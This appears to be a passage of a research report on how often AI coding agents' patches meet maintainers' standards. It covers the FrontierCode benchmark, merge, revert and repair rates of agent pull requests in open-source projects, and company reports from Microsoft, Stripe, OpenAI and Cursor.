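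The refusal has a practical basis, unlike a preference about where to break a line, because the agent's patch could cause trouble later. If the maintainer changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a log file, the first version moves the whole message there. The second moves only "This option deletes old files" and leaves "Make a backup first" on the screen. The maintainer presumably wanted the function so that future changes to warnings could be made in one place, and the agent's patch partly defeats that purpose. The agent also had a hint in the task description, which said to put all warning logs in the new function.

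The severity of the fault is debatable. Another maintainer might merge the patch and tidy it up afterwards, or doubt that anyone will redirect the warnings. In an ordinary review, the problem would take one comment to explain and probably a minute to fix. FrontierCode gives the patch a zero, the same score as a patch that prints no warnings at all. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) objects that written criteria make subjective judgment "more consistent and traceable, not objective". That is true, but an agent that works for a maintainer has to meet that maintainer's standards, including the debatable ones.

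Purely stylistic criteria have little effect on the totals. On the benchmark's 100 hardest tasks, Opus 4.8 cleared every blocker in 37.3 percent of its runs and had an average score of 34.3 percent, according to the website Agentpedia. Its passing patches therefore earned about 92 percent of the available points, and non-blockers lowered its average by only three percentage points. Nearly all the lost points came from blockers, so the score's validity depends on how well the maintainers chose them. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't count how many blockers resemble the one for `LOG_WARNING()`.

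### Requirements that nobody wrote down

In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version. The company argues that models have become very good at following long, careful specifications, while users increasingly give them short, informal ones. For contrast, it cites a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, that asks for a faster version of a software library. The instructions specify that the library must be 5,000 times faster, and even that the number 1 and the value "True" should count as equal.

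The new version draws on 55 percent more codebases, has 43 percent more blockers, and adds security patches and performance work. Its reference solutions change 67 percent more files and 89 percent more lines than those in version 1.1, a revision of the original benchmark.

Many of the criteria concern what Cognition calls *thoroughness*. They cover conditions for correct behavior that the request doesn't state but an agent can infer from it and the codebase. In one of Cognition's examples, a ticket describes a bug in one part of the code, and a similar part has the same bug. In the shop, the customer complains about the checkout, but the subscription renewal page might compare codes in the same faulty way. A thorough engineer would search for other copies of the comparison and fix them too.

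Some SWE-bench tasks were unfair because of unstated requirements, but an agent can reasonably be expected to work out others. It can find the faulty renewal page by searching the codebase, but nothing it receives mentions that the SymPy developers resolved two other issues in the same pull request. A reasonable rule is that an unstated requirement is fair if a competent newcomer with the same materials would probably arrive at it. People could still disagree about some cases, such as whether the Django patch should have handled numeric passwords.

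A thorough fix can also go beyond the ticket's scope. An agent that repairs the renewal page changes a file that isn't mentioned in the ticket, and some maintainers would prefer a separate pull request for that change. A human contributor who wasn't sure would ask, but the agent in FrontierCode works alone and has to guess.

Cognition's standard is sometimes stricter than the projects' own, so a patch could fail FrontierCode even though the real maintainer would have merged it. In 80 percent of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60 percent in version 1.0. Some differences come from edge cases that the original developers missed. In one case, an agent that Cognition used for auditing found a security hole in the project's own code, and the company reported it to the maintainers.

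### What the scores mean

When FrontierCode appeared in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3 percent on the Main set, the 100 hardest tasks. Version 1.1 followed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it gives a zero to any run in which the agent looked up a source containing the solution. In October, Cognition published scores on versions 1.1 and 2.0 for the same eight models:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
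|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1 percent on version 2.0, as Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The scores of 34.3, 54.6, 45.5 and 49.1 don't form a single series, because the apparent decline in October reflects only a change in the test. Comparisons within a version are safer. On version 1.0, Claude Fable 5 scored 46.3 percent on the Main set and Opus 4.8 scored 34.3, according to Digital Applied (2026). On version 2.0, Fable 5.2 is 3.6 points ahead of Opus 5.5.

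A lead of a few points means little, partly because of how Cognition picks the figures. Most models offer several levels of "reasoning effort", which control how much they work on a problem before answering. Cognition averages five runs at each level and reports the best level, so a model with more levels has more chances of a lucky result. More effort doesn't always help. Franzen notes that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $44.70 per task at its maximum setting and scored lower than at a cheaper one. At an even lower setting, it cost $6.72 per task and roughly matched the score of Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, which cost $12.82.

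It would also be wrong to conclude from 49.1 percent that maintainers would refuse half of an agent's ordinary pull requests. The result depends heavily on which tasks are in the set. In June, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3 percent on the hardest 100 and 51.8 percent on all 150. Its score on the 50 easiest must then have been roughly:

(150 × 51.8 − 100 × 34.3) ÷ 50 ≈ 87 percent

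The same calculation gives about 55 percent for the middle group of 50. All three groups come from well-run projects with demanding maintainers, so high standards alone don't explain the model's poor results on the hard tasks.

### How far to trust the results

Cognition has a commercial interest in the results. It sells a coding agent that runs on other companies' models, so it ranks its own suppliers. One of FrontierCode's creators, Silas Alberti, also praises GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's launch page for the model. The rankings don't obviously favor Cognition. The company has released earlier models under the SWE name, so SWE-2 is presumably its own, and that model fell from third place on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0. But because the tasks are private, outsiders have to take Cognition's word on how fair the criteria are.

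METR, which sells no coding agent, also found that many patches fall short of maintainers' standards. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes ten tasks from private company codebases, each with its own rules and coding style. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved them in 38.8 percent of its runs. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, but agents cannot have memorized the solutions because neither the code nor the fixes are public.

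Using language models as graders is a smaller problem than it may seem. FrontierCode tests correctness with ordinary tests where it can and leaves the more subjective criteria to a model. Human judgment is imperfect too, as METR's maintainers rejected 32 percent of the patches their own projects had already merged. A model at least applies the same written criterion to every patch. But if it has a bias, perhaps toward code that resembles its own, averaging five runs won't remove it.

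The lack of a human comparison is more serious. METR could compare agents' work with merged human work, but Lu and colleagues report no score for engineers who attempt the tasks under the same conditions. An agent at 45.5 percent would be close behind skilled newcomers to these projects if they scored 60 percent on a first attempt, but far behind if they scored 95. FrontierCode can therefore show which agents come closer to the maintainers' standards, but not how they compare with the people who might otherwise do the work.

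Both studies also judge a first attempt, whereas real contributors revise their work after a review. When METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80 percent of the way to being mergeable, the unadjusted gap between tests and maintainers fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points. Roughly a third of the gap therefore came from patches that were nearly mergeable and might have needed only a comment or two. The other patches needed more, and reviewing either kind takes someone's time.

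Developers may make up much of the difference between a stronger model and a weaker one. A US export-control order took Claude Fable 5 offline for about two and a half weeks in June 2026, and most of the developers using it in Claude Code went back to Opus 4.8. Their merge rates barely changed despite the 12-point gap between the two models on FrontierCode, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), which summarizes a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard. The evidence is observational and covers a short period. Developers may have given the weaker model easier work or corrected it more often. If so, first-attempt scores matter less to a team that reviews and corrects everything than to a company that wants agents to merge on their own.

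## What happens to agents' pull requests in live open-source projects

Open-source projects review code in public, so researchers can see how often maintainers merged agents' pull requests and, less clearly, how well the code held up afterwards. Nearly a million of these pull requests are available for study. Most date from 2025, so they come from older agents than the ones with the best benchmark scores.

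### How researchers find agents' work

Most of the studies draw on one dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents (Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) opened in 116,211 GitHub projects before August 2025. A smaller, more detailed set covers 33,596 pull requests from the 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of a "like").

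GitHub doesn't reliably record whether a person or an agent wrote a change, so the dataset identifies agents' work by the traces they leave. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) lists the search terms. Codex, Copilot and Cursor work on branches (separate lines of development) whose names begin with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/". Devin has its own GitHub account, and Claude Code adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude".

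If a developer renames the branch or deletes the line, the agent's work looks human. So the human comparison groups probably contain some agent code, which would make agents and people look more alike than they are. The method also finds some agents more easily than others. Codex accounts for 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests in the smaller set and Claude Code for 459, partly because many developers run Claude Code on their own machines.

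### Merge rates by agent

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues took the popular Python projects from AIDev and downloaded their closed pull requests up to November 20, 2025. That gave them 220,612 pull requests from 489 projects, including 9,428 by agents. The projects merged 7,293 of the agents' pull requests, or 77.4 percent.

| Agent | Closed pull requests | Merged | Merge rate | Adjusted for project |
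|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 6,057 | 5,451 | 90.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude Code | 219 | 166 | 75.8% | 84.3% |
| Copilot | 1,259 | 874 | 69.4% | 59.6% |
| Cursor | 541 | 291 | 53.8% | 63.9% |
| Devin | 1,355 | 512 | 37.8% | 43.0% |

The original table's caption labels the merged column "rejected". This must be a mistake, because Codex's merge rate would then be 10 percent, but it is 73.5 percent in the paper's statistical model.

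Codex opened almost two thirds of the agents' pull requests, so it dominates the pooled figure. Without it, the rate falls to about 55 percent:

(7,293 − 5,451) ÷ (9,428 − 6,057) ≈ 0.55

The last column of the table estimates each agent's merge rate in a typical project. The estimates come from a model that gives each project its own baseline, since some projects merge nearly everything and others are selective. Codex's rate drops by more than 16 points, which suggests that many of its pull requests went to projects that merge readily. Cursor moves ahead of Copilot, and Claude Code ahead of Codex, but neither difference is statistically significant.

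People had 84 to 86 percent of their pull requests merged in the same group of projects. That comparison mixes trusted insiders with strangers, and an author's standing helped explain merge decisions even before agents existed, as *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) points out. Watanabe and colleagues made a fairer comparison by holding the author constant. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), they found that projects merged Claude Code's pull requests less often than those the same authors wrote themselves.

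### Why a merge rate is not a closure rate

These figures don't measure the share of tickets that agents can close. Studies also calculate merge rates differently. In the first version of AIDev, projects had merged 38.2 percent of Copilot's pull requests and rejected 32.1 percent, and the rest were still open. Copilot's merge rate rises to 54 percent if the open pull requests are excluded.

A larger problem is that many failed attempts never become pull requests. LogicStar, which tracks agents' activity on GitHub, notes that Codex creates a pull request only after a person approves the work, whereas Copilot opens a draft without approval. Suppose the two agents attempt the same ten tickets and each produces six good patches. The developer using Codex reviews the results privately, discards the four bad patches and submits the other six, which the project merges. Copilot's ten drafts are all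 public, and the project merges the six good ones. Codex's merge rate is 100 percent and Copilot's is 60 percent, though they did equally well.

Developers also choose which work to give agents. In the first version of AIDev, documentation made up 21.3 percent of Codex's pull requests in projects with more than 500 stars, compared with 7.8 percent of people's. Projects merged 88.6 percent of Codex's documentation changes and 76.5 percent of people's, so the large share of documentation work raises Codex's overall merge rate.

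The person who merges a pull request may be the one who gave the agent the task. According to Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, another tracker, a high merge rate with a low review rate indicates self-merging rather than approval by a second person. A project's owner can merge anything, so a self-merge shows only that the owner was satisfied.

Finally, many of these pull requests may not answer a ticket. AIDev's smaller set contains 4,923 links between pull requests and GitHub issues, so at most 15 percent of its 33,596 pull requests have an issue attached. Some of the others will have answered tickets in private systems or requests made in a chat. Copilot usually starts from an issue that a maintainer assigns to it, while Devin takes requests through Slack or a web page, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). But a developer who asks an agent to tidy a documentation page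 may never have written a ticket for it.

### Which changes projects merge

Merge rates vary widely by type of change. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined all 33,596 pull requests in AIDev's smaller set. Projects merged 84 percent of documentation changes, 79 percent of changes to automated checks and 74 percent of changes to build settings, compared with 64 percent of bug fixes and 55 percent of performance improvements.

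Bug fixes are the closest match to an ordinary ticket. Projects merged 82 percent of Codex's fixes, 68 percent of Cursor's, 57 percent of Claude Code's, 43 percent of Devin's and 42 percent of Copilot's. Codex again raises the overall merge rate, which obscures the weaker results. Without Codex, projects merged about 46 percent of the agents' fixes.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues grouped their Python pull requests by subject and found a similar pattern. Merge rates were high for dependency updates, typing errors and the scripts that run automated checks. They were lower for new functions, evaluating machine-learning models and code that connects a program to a language model. Such work depends more on knowledge of the project, and reviewers can't check it as quickly as a dependency update.

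Larger changes were also less likely to be merged, as were those that failed the project's checks. In Ehsani and colleagues' data, each additional failed check was associated with about 15 percent lower odds of merging. Splitting a large change into small ones wouldn't necessarily get it merged, because the large changes may have been attempts at harder problems.

### Why the rest fail

Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 unmerged pull requests to find out why projects reject agents' work, and read the 562 that were still accessible. They balanced the sample across the five agents, so the proportions don't represent all unmerged work.

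| Main reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| Closed without any meaningful human response | 228 |
| Duplicate of another pull request | 142 |
| Failed build or tests | 99 |
| Wrong or incomplete code | 34 |
| Feature that the project did not want | 24 |
| Other | 35 |

Nobody had seriously reviewed the largest group, and some of these pull requests sat untouched until a program closed them for inactivity. The record doesn't show whether their code was good. Duplicates were the second-largest group, and also one of the most common causes among the unmerged bug fixes that Alam and colleagues examined. A duplicate may mean that a colleague solved the problem first, or that the developer started several attempts and kept one. The "other" row includes 13 pull requests with no functional content, such as one titled "testing DO NOT MERGE", which nobody meant to merge.

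Faults in the code account for 133 of the 562, or 24 percent. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) reports that Peralta and colleagues studied 717 agent pull requests by hand and found a clear agent failure in 35.7 percent of rejections. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a finding that 33 percent of rejections had no visible reason.

An unmerged pull request is therefore weak evidence of bad code. It still leaves the ticket open, and the agent may be partly at fault even when its code is sound. An engineer would normally check whether a colleague was already working on the same bug, and would ask before building a feature that the maintainers might not want. But people's pull requests also go unanswered, and Ehsani and colleagues did not apply the same categories to human work, so we can't tell from their counts which of these failures are specific to agents.

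### Whether merged code lasts

Reverts and later repairs are better evidence of whether a ticket stayed closed. Researchers have tracked merged code in several ways, and their results seem to conflict. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted reverts, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for later fixes. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) looked for new functions that soon disappeared. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them.

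| Study | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Reverts in the change's main file within 90 days | 6.1% for Codex to 14.5% for Devin; 11.5% for people |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Pull requests that repair the change within 30 days | Odds 1.62 times as high for agents |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | Bugs that trace back to the change | Agents slightly lower, mostly within chance |
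| Pham and Ghaleb | New functions and classes later removed | 7.33% for agents; 4.10% for people |

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' study of later fixes comes closest to answering the question. For each merged pull request in projects with at least 500 stars, they listed every bug fix that touched the same file in the next 30 days. At least one such fix followed 22.9 percent of the agents' merges. Two of the researchers read a sample of merges paired with later fixes to decide whether the fix repaired a fault in the merge, and a language model classified the rest. By this measure, only 4.5 percent of the agents' merges needed a repair. A person checked 60 pairs that the model had classified as repairs and agreed with 54.

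They then compared agents with people over the same months and found that 3.68 percent of agents' merges were repaired, against 2.34 percent of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' merges, though the data are compatible with values from 1.10 to 2.39. The comparison ends in June 2025 and includes only four merges by Cursor and no repaired merge by Copilot, so it mainly describes Codex and Devin as they were then.

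The drop from 22.9 to 4.5 percent means that roughly four in five merges with a later bug fix in the same file had not needed a repair. A study that only counts later edits to a file will therefore mostly measure how often the file changes, rather than how often merged code needs repair.

#### Reverts

Kraishan counted reverts by taking the file that each merged pull request changed most and flagging later commits (saved sets of edits) to that file whose messages looked like reverts. In a busy file, the revert may have undone somebody else's change. The method also misses cases where a developer rewrites the code without labelling the change a revert.

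By this measure, Codex's merged pull requests had about half the human odds of being reverted. Devin's had 1.31 times the human odds, and those from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ clearly from people's. Codex again changes the overall result. The agents' combined revert rate is about 7.7 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for people, but without Codex it is about 13 percent.

Codex's low revert rate may partly reflect which projects are in the sample. The human pull requests come from 810 projects, where agents opened 9,750 pull requests. But the revert figures include 17,756 merges by Codex alone, so many of those merges must come from projects with no human comparison. If those projects are less active, their files will have fewer reverts of any kind. People had also approved Codex's work before it became public, which should have removed some of the worst code.

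Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, by contrast, found more repairs for Codex (5.5 percent of merges) than for Devin (3.7 percent). Both results can be right, because a team may fix a small fault by merging another change and revert only the changes it wants to remove altogether.

#### Rewriting

Pham and Ghaleb found that nearly 93 percent of the new functions and classes written by agents were still there at the end of the study. When someone did remove a function or class, it had lasted a median of 3 days if an agent wrote it and 34 days if a person did.

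The way the researchers collected the data may exaggerate the difference. They appear to have searched for later changes only within their own sample, which contains all the agents' pull requests that AIDev found in popular projects but only a selection of the human ones. Many later changes to human code would then be missing. They also pooled the data from all the projects. They suggest that some of the early removals occur because much of what agents write is documentation and tests, which change often.

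Code may also be removed quickly because developers work differently with agents. A developer who can get a new version in ten minutes may merge a rough one on Monday and replace it on Wednesday, whereas a colleague writing by hand would have revised it before submitting. The finished code may be equally good, but anyone who relied on Monday's version would have been using rougher code until Wednesday.

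Other evidence on rewriting is mixed. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, studied about 110,000 pull requests from June to August 2025, including some from obscure projects, where most agent activity takes place. They too found that agents' code changed more over time than people's. Rahman and Shihab, as summarized by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, found that developers modified agents' code less often than human code, but that more of the modifications were corrections.

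Kraishan found no extra rewriting of agents' code, but he divided the number of later commits by the size of the original change. One later commit therefore counts as 2 per hundred lines for a 50-line change but only 0.2 for a 500-line change. The median pull request changed 495 lines for Claude Code and 52 for people, so Claude Code's very low score (0.5, against 5.3 for people) is weak evidence of the quality of its code.

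#### Bugs

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones from the same projects and periods. They looked for later bug fixes by searching commit messages for words like "fix" or "crash". They then used the SZZ algorithm to find the commits that had last changed the repaired lines, and counted those commits as the source of the bug. Agents' pull requests contained such commits slightly less often than people's in all four periods, but the difference was negligible in size and statistically significant in only one period.

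This is weak evidence that agents and humans introduce bugs at similar rates, because the tracing is unreliable. In an earlier test of the same software, only 39 percent of the commits it flagged had introduced a bug, and it missed a third of those that had. Such errors make two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose the software flags 10 of 100 human changes, 4 of them correctly. If agents introduced 50 percent more bugs, it would flag 12 of 100 agent changes, 6 correctly and 6 wrongly. The 50 percent difference would appear as 20 percent, which could be missed in a small sample.

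Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had a smaller sample but examined what each fix repaired, so their result deserves more weight. The best estimate is that merged code from early-2025 agents needed repair somewhat more often than merged code written by people, though repairs were uncommon for both.

#### Who does the repairs

Among pull requests that repaired an agent's faulty change, the same agent opened 69.6 percent and people opened 27.4 percent. A person presumably noticed many of the faults and told the agent to fix them, so these figures don't show that agents maintain their own code without prompting. People may do most of the routine upkeep. Sawada and colleagues followed 508 agent-generated files and found that people made 83.2 percent of the commits to them.

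Little in a pull request's record predicted whether it would need repair after merging. The clearest predictor was the number of commits made before the merge. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing repair. A maintainer could reasonably look more closely at pull requests with many commits.

### Security weaknesses

Kraishan also searched the lines that agents and people added for patterns that often indicate a security weakness, such as a password written directly into the code. The search covered 8,933 pull requests in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, whether or not the projects had merged them. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9 percent of the agents' pull requests and 4.6 percent of people's. The agents' rate is still lower without Codex, at about 3.5 percent.

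Agents had the advantage mostly because they less often wrote passwords and other credentials into the code (0.9 percent against 2.2 percent) and less often used commands that run text as code (0.2 percent against 0.8 percent).

Claude Code was the exception, with a pattern in 9.5 percent of its pull requests. These were several times larger than the other agents' pull requests, so each had more chances to contain one. Per line of code, Claude Code's rate was only slightly above the human rate.

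A text search finds only weaknesses with a recognizable form. It would catch a database password in the shop's checkout code, but not a checkout that lets any customer use a staff code, because nothing in the text looks wrong. Some matches are also harmless, such as a dummy password in a test. The result is good evidence that agents avoided a few well-known bad practices, but it doesn't show that their code was harder to attack.

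### Tests, and the first data from 2026

Few studies of open-source projects cover agents from 2026. Merge rates showed no clear, steady improvement during 2025. Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* that only Devin's rate rose consistently, by 0.77 percent a week over 32 weeks. In Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data, the rates for Claude Code and Copilot rose over time, while Codex's fell.

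Amplifying gives higher merge rates on an undated page that appears to be more recent: 91.5 percent for Claude Code, 87.1 for Codex, 80.5 for Copilot, 66.4 for Cursor and 61.3 for Devin. Copilot's rate is almost double the 43 percent that Ehsani and colleagues found. Better models, a different mix of projects or more self-merging may explain some of the increase. Review habits have also changed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over half to about 12 percent by February 2026.

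The best recent comparison with human work concerns tests. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) analyzed 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. Agents had taken part in 18,375 of them. Across all projects, 60.1 percent of the pull requests with agents changed test code, compared with 59.4 percent of those without. Within the same project, and for changes of the same size, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times as high when an agent took part.

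Pooling can hide such a difference because projects vary in both their standards and their use of agents. Suppose one project insists on tests and rarely uses agents, while another is lax and uses them heavily:

| | People's changes with tests | Agents' changes with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Strict project | 80 of 100 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Lax project | 2 of 10 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Both together | 82 of 110 (75%) | 39 of 110 (35%) |

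Agents do better in each project but much worse when the projects are pooled. Pooling could also distort the figures on rewriting and reverts, in either direction.

Milanese and colleagues also found that pull requests with agents were more likely to add tests, and that the new tests more often included an explicit check of the result. In the 95 projects they could build and run, they found no difference in how much of the changed code the tests covered. Among pull requests that contained only tests, those from agents covered 11.1 percentage points less of the relevant code, but this result comes from only 11 projects.

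Pull requests with agents were less likely to modify or delete existing tests, which could become a problem as a program changes. Milanese and colleagues cite an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which coding agents repaired failing tests but did worst with passing tests that no longer checked the right behavior. If the shop starts issuing case-sensitive codes, an old test that enters "SPRING10" will keep passing, so an agent working from test results will get no signal to add a test that "kT4m" and "KT4M" give different discounts.

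## What companies report from their own codebases

Companies keep most of their code private, so outsiders cannot count merges and reverts there as they can in open-source projects. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, and several of them sell coding agents. Their reports tend to blur three measures:

1. The share of code that AI wrote.
2. The number of agents' changes that the company merged.
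3. The share of tickets assigned to agents that the agents closed without human repair.

Suppose the online shop assigns 100 tickets to an agent. Engineers merge 35 of the results unchanged, correct 25 before merging them, and discard 40. The corrections are short, so the agent still wrote 95 percent of the merged code. The shop can truthfully report "95 percent AI-written code" or "60 agent changes merged", but the agent closed only 35 percent of its tickets without corrections. Companies seldom publish that last figure, which is the only one of the three that shows whether agents can close tickets.

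### Why the share of code says little

Anthropic's figure of about 90 percent for Claude Code is an example of the first measure. It doesn't show how many attempts engineers discarded or how often they had to explain the fix. The percentage also rises when an agent writes 300 lines where an engineer would have written 30.

More code doesn't bring a matching increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. They estimate the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that run unattended:

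| Output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the stages people still handle, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. Extra code is of little use if nobody has time to check it. The study is observational and leaves out most internal company software, so the exact multiples may not apply to that software. Still, it shows how the AI-written share of a company's code could approach 100 percent while its releases rise by less than a third.

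### Microsoft's count for dotnet/runtime

*Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026), by Microsoft engineer Stephen Toub, comes closest to reporting the third measure. The dotnet/runtime codebase is the core of .NET, a platform that runs other programs, including most of Microsoft's own services. The codebase is open source, but Microsoft's engineers do much of the work on it.

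Between May 2025 and March 2026, maintainers asked the Copilot agent for 878 pull requests. They merged 535 and closed 253 without merging, and 90 were still open. The merge rate was therefore 67.9 percent of the 788 decided pull requests, compared with 87.1 percent for those by Microsoft's employees. People had added their own commits to 280 of the agent's merged pull requests, which leaves 255 without any:

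255 ÷ 788 ≈ 32 percent

This is the best available estimate of the third measure, but it could be too low or too high. It could be too low because some of the human commits were small adjustments that a maintainer could make faster than explain. Another 112 pull requests closed automatically because nobody reviewed them within 30 days, and some of those may have contained good code. The estimate could be too high because a reviewer can direct a repair without writing any code. Only 158 pull requests, about 20 percent of those decided, needed no further commits after the first human comment. Only 464 of the 878 link to an issue, so many of the others may not have addressed a ticket.

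People other than the author had added commits to 52.3 percent of the agent's merged pull requests, compared with 10.3 percent of the human ones.

The maintainers also chose tasks that suited the agent. It ran only on Linux and couldn't compile code written for Windows, so they usually did Windows-specific work themselves. Merge rates ranged from 84.7 percent for removing old code to 54.5 percent for performance improvements. Bug fixes, the largest group, had a rate of 69.4 percent.

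Two fixes that count equally in these figures show how much the agent's contribution can vary. In one, Toub told the agent he suspected that two parts of a program were interfering with each other's data, and suggested a rough solution. The agent confirmed the cause, wrote the fix and added a test. In the other, the agent found an obscure bug in a text-search engine and fixed it with one line. Toub reviewed that change in five minutes and estimated that finding the bug himself would have taken hours, perhaps a day. The second fix is stronger evidence that the agent can work end to end, because the agent made the diagnosis.

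A merged fix may also cover only part of a problem. One engineer reported that .NET's functions for decoding Base64, a way of writing data as text, sometimes rejected valid input that contained spaces. The agent fixed the reported case, and the maintainers merged the change. The engineer then found variations of the same bug, reopened the issue and submitted another pull request. The case still counts as a merge, not a revert, because the agent's code was correct and stayed in place.

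That limits what we can conclude from the revert rate. Maintainers reverted 3 of the agent's 535 merged changes (0.6 percent) and 33 of the 4,251 others (0.8 percent). The agent's code evidently did not lead to many reverts, but three reverts are too few to establish that it was safer. The search also covered only pull requests with "revert" in the title.

A count of merged changes leaves out the time spent on review. On one flight, Toub used his phone to start nine pull requests, seven of which the maintainers eventually merged. He estimated that the pull requests created five to nine hours of review work for his colleagues.

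### What Stripe, OpenAI and Cursor leave out

Stripe's *Minions* (2026) describes unattended agents that the payments company built for its own engineers. An engineer usually starts one with a Slack message, and it works without further instructions until it has a change ready for review. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, describes an internal OpenAI product whose team banned handwritten code altogether. Cursor's *Insights Lab* covers agents that Cursor's customers run on remote machines. The companies count different things:

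| Company | Who chose the tasks | Who reviewed the changes | What the company counted | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Maintainers | Maintainers | Pull requests started, merged, closed and edited by people | Tickets that people later reopened |
| Stripe | Engineers | The engineer who started the run, then a colleague | Merged pull requests with no human-written code | Runs that engineers discarded or finished by hand |
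| OpenAI | The product's engineers | Mostly other agents | Merged pull requests and lines of code | Failed runs, and merges that repaired earlier ones |
| Cursor | Developers | Not stated | Conversations that led to a pull request, and pull requests merged | Changes that people repaired before merging |

Stripe's engineers at first merged over 1,000 of these pull requests a week, and soon afterwards more than 1,300, according to Stripe's second article on the agents. Because the pull requests contain no human-written code, Stripe has in effect published the numerator of the third measure, but not the denominator, which is the number of runs engineers start. Merging 1,300 pull requests a week would mean a success rate of about 87 percent if engineers started 1,500 runs, but 26 percent if they started 5,000. Engineers look at each result before they open a pull request, and Stripe notes that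 an imperfect run can be a good starting point for manual work. The count of merged pull requests excludes those runs. Port's *Inside the Software Factory* lists the figures that Stripe has published about its agents, and they do not include a success rate.

The rise from 1,000 to 1,300 may therefore mean that the agents improved or that engineers used them more. According to InfoQ (2026), Cameron Bernhardt, an engineering manager at Stripe, wrote that the agents are "increasingly producing changes end-to-end". The agents' work ends with a pull request for a person to review, several stages before a fault is fixed in production and stays fixed.

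OpenAI's team started from an empty codebase in August 2025. Over five months, three engineers (later seven) merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and the product grew to about a million lines. AI wrote 100 percent of the code because the team required it, so that figure doesn't measure how capable the agents were. When an agent failed, the engineers improved its tools or instructions and had it try again.

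The number of merges is also hard to interpret. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up poor code from the agents, and later gave much of that work to other agents, which open their own pull requests. Each merged repair adds to the total, so a messier codebase can produce a higher count. Lopopolo estimates that the product took a tenth of the time that writing it by hand would have taken, but there was no second team to compare with. He also warns against assuming that the results would carry over to a codebase without similar investment. The product had hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers. Mistakes there would do less harm than in a payment system, which helps explain why the team let agents merge changes with few checks.

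Cursor provides more data on how often its agents' work gets merged. It tracks what share of conversations with its remote agents lead to a pull request, and what share of those pull requests merge. In June 2026, between 59 and 67 percent of the pull requests merged, depending on the group of conversations. Multiplying the two shares gives the share of conversations that end in a merged change. If half of the conversations lead to a pull request and developers merge 60 percent of those, the result is 30 percent. This still isn't the share of tickets closed, since some conversations are just questions and one ticket may take several conversations. Cursor's better-known internal figure is that these agents produce about 30 percent of the pull requests the company merges into its own code, according to Aigazine, but that figure doesn't show how many attempts the agents made.

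### The study of companies using Cursor

Suproteem Sarkar, a researcher at the University of Chicago, compared companies and found that they merged 39 percent more pull requests after Cursor's agent became the default, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025). The share of merged work that companies soon reverted did not rise significantly, and the share of bug fixes fell.

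The study was not a randomized experiment. As *Cursor Enterprise Case Studies* explains, Sarkar compared companies that already used Cursor when the agent launched with companies that did not use it, and measured how much each group changed. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. Suppose both groups merged 100 pull requests a week before the launch. Afterwards the Cursor group merges 150 and the other group 108. The second group shows what would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is:

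150 ÷ 108 ≈ 1.39, or 39 percent more

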